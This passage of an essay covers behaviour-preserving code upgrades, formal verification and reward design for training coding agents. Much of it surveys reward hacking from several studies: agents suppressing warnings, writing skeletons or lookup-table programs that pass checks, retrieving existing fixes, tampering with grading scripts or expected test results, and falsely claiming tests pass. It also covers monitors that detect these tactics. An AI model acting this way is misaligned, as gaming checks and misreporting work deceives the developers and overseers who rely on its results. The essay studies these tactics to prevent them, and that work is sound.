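`bisect` needs a failing test and a compiler that can switch individual loops between the old and new behavior. It would also suit Rust's drop-order change if the compiler could switch one function at a time. A library upgrade has no such switch, but a programmer can search the library's releases or commits for the point where the test starts to fail. Comparing library calls, as BBCFixer does, can also narrow down the cause.

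A compiler can also apply a version line incorrectly. In January 2026, Go's developers fixed a bug that gave some code marked as Go 1.21 the new loop behavior. A program that should have printed 333 printed 012. A team that had upgraded only its compiler would have had no reason to expect any change, so it makes sense to run the same comparison even for upgrades that are supposed to preserve behavior.

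### Proving that two versions agree

Formal verification covers all possible inputs, while tests and `bisect` cover only the inputs that somebody tried. It involves writing a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and proving mathematically that the program meets it. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies every step of the proof.

Until recently, formal verification took too much work for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are about the compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

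The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes these test programs fail, and it found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026).

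For most of the libraries, the proofs show that the code never makes a memory error, but not that its answers are right. A pricing library that returned 30 instead of 0 would still pass. For an upgrade, the statement to prove would be the earlier definition of a preserving fix, *new(p′, x) = old(p, x)* for every allowed input *x*. Writing a specification is normally hard, but here the old program already is one. The Anthropic project suggests that AI could do a large share of the proof work, although agreement between two programs is a stronger property than the absence of memory errors and may be much harder to prove.

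Somebody still has to decide which behaviors the equation covers. If the specification for the Rust function `measure` compares only return values, the proof succeeds and is valid, but it doesn't cover the order of the printed lines. Adding the printed output to the specification makes the proof fail, as it should. The log-file example would need a specification that also describes how threads interact, but the Anthropic proofs cover only single-threaded programs.

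Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that because proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck is now this kind of decision. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but the `measure` example supports their point.

If the owner wants some of the new behavior, the equation has to allow exceptions:

*new(p′, x) = old(p, x) for every x outside E, and new(p′, x) = want(x) for every x in E*

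*E* is the set of inputs whose results should change, and *want* gives their new results. Neither the old program nor the new library contains this information.

### Which differences does the owner want?

The same problem affects the weaker methods. Write *D* for the inputs on which the upgraded program disagrees with the old one:

*D = { x : new(p′, x) ≠ old(p, x) }*

Recorded tests find some members of *D*, `bisect` traces a difference to a line of code, and a proof can show that *D* is empty. None of these methods shows whether a particular difference is a mistake.

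Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes a similar obstacle in security research. A logic bug breaks an unwritten rule about how the software should work, and automated tools rarely detect it because nothing crashes. An upgrade is easier to check because the old version provides a reference answer for every input, though that answer may be wrong.

At Google, all but one of the test failures caused by the new loop behavior came from faulty tests. One typical test was meant to check that 1, 2, 4 and 6 are all even. Its four checks ran after the loop had finished, when the shared variable held 6, so each of them checked 6 and the test passed. Under the new behavior, one of them checked 1 and correctly failed. A rule that automatically rejected any change in test results would have preserved the bug.

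Most of these bugs disappeared unnoticed. A checker with no false positives found the same mistake in 20 of every 8,000 test packages, but only one of the 20 failed after the change. The other 19 began to check what they were meant to check and still passed.

Only one failure wasn't due to a faulty test. It came from a low-level program that must not allocate new memory because it runs when another program is crashing, and the new loop allocated some. Most owners would ignore a small difference in memory use, but here it caused the failure.

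Go Wiki's *LoopvarExperiment* states that the Go team had "yet to see any real programs that execute incorrectly" because of the change. Go 101's *for loop semantic changes in go 1.22* (2024) is more critical and includes a short program that prints 12 under the old meaning and 6 under the new one. Both can be right, since a change that helps nearly everyone can still break some programs.

Experience with Go also shows that having people review every difference isn't enough. Chase and Cox considered a tool that would rewrite all the affected loops to keep their old meaning, leaving people to review the rewrites and undo them one by one. They rejected it, partly because it would cause many needless edits and partly because they doubted that reviewers would recognize the buggy loops. Even when a failing test had proved that a particular loop was wrong, finding the exact mistake was hard. Let's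 Encrypt, which issues security certificates for websites, had such a bug in code that its developers had carefully reviewed. The code's author had copied one of the two loop variables to avoid the problem, but not the other. The bug affected more than three million certificates, according to the Go Wiki.

### A combined check

A reviewer is more likely to decide correctly when the report lists few differences and gives the specific place and the old and new results for each. A harness could combine the methods above to produce such a report. Nobody seems to have tested the whole combination, but most of its parts exist.

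1. Before the upgrade, turn on the lints that prepare for it and save their output. Rust's drop-order lint prints nothing once the edition has changed.
2. Have an agent write tests for the flagged code and for code that calls the changed library. Run them twice under the old version, recording return values, printed output and files. Results that differ between the two runs, such as random IDs, are noise.
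3. Change only the version and run the tests again. This is the run that the four-state rule behind DepBench leaves out, and it shows what the upgrade does by itself.
4. Let the agent edit the code, then run the tests a third time.
5. Trace each remaining difference to a line of code or a library call, and group differences that have the same cause.
6. Send the owner the remaining differences, together with every new suppression and the agent's reason for it.

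The results for three of the earlier examples might look like this. The `utcnow()` test runs on a computer set to UTC+2, with its clock fixed at noon UTC on June 1, 2026.

| Code | Old version | New version, no edits | After the agent's edits | Question for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pandas prices | 10, 20, 0 | 10, 20, 30 | 10, 20, 0 | None |
| Order of destruction in `measure` | local, temporary | temporary, local | temporary, local | Does anything rely on the order? |
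| Timestamp from `utcnow()` | 1780308000 | 1780308000 | 1780315200 | Does stored data use the old timestamps? |

The last row shows why it helps to run the version change separately. The agent changed the timestamp by following the deprecation warning; the Python upgrade itself didn't alter it. Someone comparing only the start and the end would have attributed the change to the upgrade.

In the `measure` row, the agent suppressed the warning without changing the code. If it has read both destructors and found that they only print, it can say so in the report, and the owner can answer in a few seconds.

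The harness should run the comparison and keep the recorded results where the agent can't edit them. Joos and colleagues' agent changed a test that had revealed a difference in line endings. An agent that can edit the recorded results could hide a difference in the same way.

Discarding noise can also hide real changes. Programs with several threads often produce slightly different results from one run to the next, so the agent could easily discard a difference caused by a change in when a lock is released. The saved lint output from the first step may be the only evidence of such a change, so the agent should report any warning about a lock even if every test gives the same result.

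## How could agents be trained to upgrade code faithfully?

A harness that compares a program's behavior before and after an upgrade can also score the agent's work, and developers can train agents on those scores. This could help more than written instructions such as DepUpgrader's, which brought modest gains, or model editing and unlearning, which change the calls a model writes without teaching it what those calls do.

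The usual method is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model attempts a task several times, and a program gives each attempt a score called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. On coding tasks, the reward normally comes from running tests. The risk is reward hacking, in which the model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

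### A reward that favors suppression

Suppose a developer wants an agent to clear upgrade warnings. The reward is 1 point if the project's tests pass, minus 0.05 for each warning that remains:

*R = T − 0.05 W*

In a project with 12 warnings, an agent that suppresses them all would score 1.0. An agent would score 0.9 if it fixed ten correctly and referred the other two to a person because the code doesn't show which behavior the owner wants.

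A common training method called GRPO can magnify this gap, even though it looks small. GRPO takes the scores from a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. A positive result makes that kind of attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Early in training, a group of four might include the two attempts above, one that leaves every warning in place (0.4), and one that breaks a test and leaves two warnings (−0.1). Suppression then gets 1.03, careful work gets 0.80, and the other two get −0.34 and −1.48, so the agent learns to suppress warnings and to work carefully more often. Later, the poor attempts disappear. If half the group suppresses everything and half works carefully, the average is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05. Suppression now gets +1 and careful work gets −1, so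 the agent learns to stop working carefully.

### Closing the loopholes

Training can discourage agents from suppressing warnings by deducting points for each new suppression, if the deduction is large enough. With a deduction of 0.01, an agent that suppresses every warning scores 0.88, less than careful work would earn, but an agent that fixes ten warnings and suppresses the two difficult ones scores 0.98. The deduction must be above 0.05 for hiding a warning to lower the score more than reporting it.

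Even with a deduction of 0.1, an agent can edit the code so that the warning disappears but the behavior changes, for example by moving a Rust temporary into a new variable at the end of the function. An agent that makes twelve such edits still scores 1.0 if the visible tests don't check the order of destruction.

The deduction also applies to justified suppressions. Suppose that in a second project, eight of the 12 warnings are false positives. An agent that suppresses those eight, fixes two and refers two scores 0.1, but it would have scored 0.4 by doing nothing.

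A better reward adds held-out tests of the program's behavior and gives credit for a correct report:

*R = T × H − 0.05 U − 0.1 V*

*H* is 1 if the upgraded program passes the held-out behavior tests and 0 otherwise. *U* is the number of remaining warnings that the agent's report doesn't correctly explain, and *V* is the number of new suppressions it doesn't correctly explain. The tests leave out the two cases that need the owner's decision.

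| Attempt | Tests and warnings only | With suppression penalty | With behavior tests and report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First project: fix 10, refer 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| First project: suppress all 12 without looking | 1.0 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| First project: 12 edits that change behavior | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Second project: suppress 8 false positives, fix 2, refer 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Second project: leave all 12, no report | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

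An agent can still exploit this reward. It loses nothing for changing behavior that the held-out tests don't cover, such as the moment a program releases a lock. It could also list every conceivable change in its report in the hope that one is right, so the reward should also deduct points for wrong explanations.

In this formula, a good report can cancel a deduction but can't earn extra points. Similarly, the rules for individual steps in *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) only subtract points, for instance for repeating a command, because a bonus could become a target for reward hacking.

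Grading the reports would probably require another language model. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a judge that looks accurate before training can fail once its verdict is part of the reward.

### What happens when compiler output is the reward?

Nobody seems to have measured whether agents learn to suppress warnings when their reward depends on the number of warnings, but a published reward has the same weakness as the first formula above. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) proposes giving an agent points after each step for removing compiler messages, with smaller amounts for safe edits and for finding the right place in the code. In its worked examples, each message removed earns 0.5 points. On the project with 12 warnings, an agent would get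 6 points from this part of the reward for suppressing all of them, and 5 for fixing ten and referring two.

Zhang's design does block one trick by giving an agent no credit if it changes which files the compiler checks. Zhang intends the points to supplement a reward for completing the task, but ordinary tests wouldn't penalize suppressing a warning either.

Models trained on compiler and linter output can learn to game it. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write small web applications. One version of the reward used only a compiler and ESLint, deducting 0.1 points per ESLint error and 0.02 per warning. The share of applications that compiled rose to about 74%, but the model had learned to write a minimal skeleton that passed both checks and displayed a blank page. The researchers solved this by adding a language model that read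 the code and judged whether it did the task. They trained each setup only once, so the exact figure could easily vary.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared rewards more systematically in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. In early experiments that rewarded only a clean result from a program analyzer, their model learned to write empty programs or only comments. They then trained models on Python problems with different rewards. In the table, "clean" means the type checker MyPy found nothing wrong.

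| Reward | Small model: works | Clean | Both | Large model: works | Clean | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| MyPy only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Tests and MyPy | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

With MyPy as the only reward, the small model (0.5 billion parameters) wrote programs that almost always passed MyPy but rarely worked. The large model (7 billion) lost only a few points. The combined reward was best for both models. However, MyPy normally accepts the type `Any`, so passing it doesn't prove that the types are informative.

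Rewarding a model only for passing tests can be just as damaging. On database tasks, it raised the share of the large model's programs that worked from 65% to 87%, but the share without a security flaw fell from 88% to 6%. Upgrade training that rewards only passing tests could similarly damage behavior that no test covers.

There is also evidence that such rewards can work well. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that static checking alone was a good substitute for running tests in three of four models. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025), a reward for code quality led to code that people preferred in blind comparisons and that was at least as correct as before. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit flawed tests very slowly,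 if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

So a flawed reward doesn't always lead to hacking. But Ouyang and colleagues trained and tested their models on short problems where the model writes new code. I expect more hacking in upgrades, because the code already has warnings to hide and behavior to break, and because a suppression comment is much easier to discover than most exploits.

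### Visible tests and looked-up answers

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far visible tests can overstate the quality of an agent's work. Agents wrote 30 kinds of program from written specifications, from a reader for the data format JSON to an operating system kernel. They could run visible tests of single features, such as individual database commands. Held-out tests then combined those features, as a real user would. The gap is the difference between the two pass rates:

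*Δ = s(visible) − s(held-out)*

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized test inputs in a table.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. An agent can honestly try to make the features work together and fail, and the finding that stronger models had smaller gaps also fits that explanation. The cause matters less for training, because a reward based on the visible tests would give almost the same score to a program whose features work together as to one whose features don't.

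Held-out tests don't help if the agent can look up the answer. Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from bugs that developers have already fixed. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that the model had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful attempts, mostly from the public web. When Cursor removed the projects' history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The drop is much smaller than the share of retrieved fixes, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix.

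Upgrade tasks taken from public projects have the same problem, because the maintainers' own upgrade is usually online. Blocking the web would also block migration guides, which a good agent ought to read, so a training environment could supply copies of the guides and release notes.

### Watching how the agent got its score

Alibaba's Qwen Team studied shortcuts during training in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). An automated review labeled Qwen-Turbo's behavior in its attempts at software tasks. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed the tests.

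| Shortcut | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing the patch with the grader in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the grading scripts | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

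Most shortcuts, with the clear exception of retrieving the solution, were associated with a lower pass rate. This is partly because the team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories, and it may also be because agents take shortcuts more often on hard tasks.

The team then added a monitor that searched the record of each attempt for known shortcuts and reduced the reward when it found one. Another agent regularly reviewed new attempts and added any new shortcuts to the list. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed with a shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, which is a good trade if the monitor classified the passes correctly. But the same monitor was used to measure these results, so some passes counted as clean may have used shortcuts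 it didn't recognize.

A similar monitor could easily look for new suppressions, disabled rules and edited tests. Wrong fixes are harder to recognize. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested models on TRACE, a set of 517 artificial coding sessions that software engineers had checked. About half contain at least one of 54 kinds of reward hack. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged each session alone and 63% when it could compare several. (The score, a macro F1, counts both missed hacks and false alarms.)

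Models were worse at detecting hacks that required understanding the code. A suppression comment is visible in the text, but a model has to understand the code to notice that a new variable reverses the order of destruction. Detection improved when more of the sessions in a comparison were honest, so a monitor might become less reliable as hacking becomes more common in the agent's attempts. These were the best models in January 2026, and newer ones probably score higher.

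Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, got much better results with a detector that reads the agent's internal states as it writes code. It scored 0.997 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They built it from 173,561 sessions in which a single 8-billion-parameter model was given prompts that encouraged shortcuts, so it may work less well on other models or on unprompted shortcuts.

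### Training against one kind of mistake

Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to stop making particular mistakes in *MiRL*. They first ran Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on 2,017 command-line tasks. A stronger model checked each step and replaced the bad ones so the run could continue. Another model sorted the 12,746 bad steps into types, and eight types covered 52.1% of the steps. The most common type was false claims about tests.

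In training, the agent starts just before one of its past mistakes instead of at the beginning of the task. It gets a reward only if it passes the tests and a judge confirms that it avoided that mistake in its next five steps.

On new examples, the rate of false claims about tests fell from 26.7% to 8.1% according to the judge used in training, and from 29.8% to 11.7% according to a different one. A version that other researchers had trained on test results alone still made false claims in 22.5% and 28.4% of cases, according to the same two judges. This is encouraging for warnings, because tests also seldom catch a careless suppression. However, Tian and colleagues tried the method on only one model and trained it once.

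They consider a type of mistake useful if it reflects a single habit, occurs often, and is recognizable from one example. "Suppresses a warning without reading the code it refers to" would qualify if it proved common. "Chooses a replacement that behaves differently" is too broad, since learning that `torch.linalg.svd` transposes its last result teaches an agent nothing about `utcnow()`. "Replaces a deprecated call without checking how the new one differs" describes a habit and might qualify.

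Applying MiRL to upgrades would require held-out behavior tests, or a wrong fix could still earn the reward. Restarting an attempt partway through is also difficult. The researchers rerun the earlier commands and discard the example unless every command gives exactly the same output, which left 219 of 640 examples. Build and test tools often print how long they took, so the harness would have to ignore differences in timing.

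The strict reward also gives the agent less to learn from. In 42.2% of groups, every attempt scored zero, compared with 27.3% when the researchers used only tests and ordinary starting points. Adding behavior tests would probably make such groups more common.

### A proposal for training data

Nobody seems to have built a dataset like the one proposed here or trained an agent on one. Each task would contain a project that runs under both an old and a new version, the full warning, a statement of what the owner wants, and held-out tests that distinguish the old behavior from the new.

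For a task that calls for a preserving fix, the tests should give these results:

| Program | Version | Project's own tests | Held-out behavior test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Old | Pass | Pass |
| Original | New | Pass | Fail |
| With a correct fix | New | Pass | Pass |

The second row shows that the change is silent. For a fix that adopts the new behavior, the behavior test would check for the new results instead, and should also check the parts of the program that have to adapt.

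The owner's intention should vary while the code stays the same. With the `measure` function from the Rust example, the same warning could appear in four tasks:

| What the task says about the printed lines | Right response |
|---|---|
| Another program relies on their current order | Preserve the old order |
| The new order is wanted, and the program that reads the lines should expect it | Adopt the new order and update that program |
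| They are only for debugging, and their order doesn't matter | Suppress the warning and give the reason |
| Nothing, although another program reads them | Ask, or preserve the old order and report it if nobody can answer |

An agent that always suppresses the warning would get only one of these right. One that always preserves the old order would do better, because in the third task its edit is merely unnecessary. A small deduction for needless edits would discourage this habit.

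*Mitigating False Positives in Static Memory Safety Analysis of Rust Programs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to classify and suppress false warnings about Rust code, which is a precedent for teaching agents to suppress warnings. For upgrade warnings, the reward should also depend on the reason the agent gives. The harness can record whether the agent opened the files containing the relevant destructors, but an agent could learn to open them without using their contents.

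The tests must not require anything that the task leaves unstated. The instructions for the ArcadeDB upgrade didn't specify which overflow behavior the maintainers wanted, so training on it would teach an agent to guess. The Qwen Team built a judge to find tasks whose tests and instructions don't match. Its best version reached an F1 score of 81%, so people would still need to review some of the tasks.

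Real examples may be hard to collect, since very few tests failed when Google switched its Go code to the new loop behavior. Developers could find more by running Rust's edition lints on many public packages and having a model write behavior tests for the flagged code. They could then check those tests with the verification methods described earlier. They could also invent small programs, since no solutions to these would exist online.

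Training tasks should include both real warnings and false alarms. If nearly every warning is real, the agent may learn to rewrite harmless code, and if nearly every warning is false, it may learn to suppress them all. Developers should also keep some kinds of change out of training and use them to test the agent. If an agent trained on Rust's drop order and pandas' chained assignment also handled Python's `utcnow()` correctly, it would probably have learned to compare behavior and not just the right answers to two warnings.
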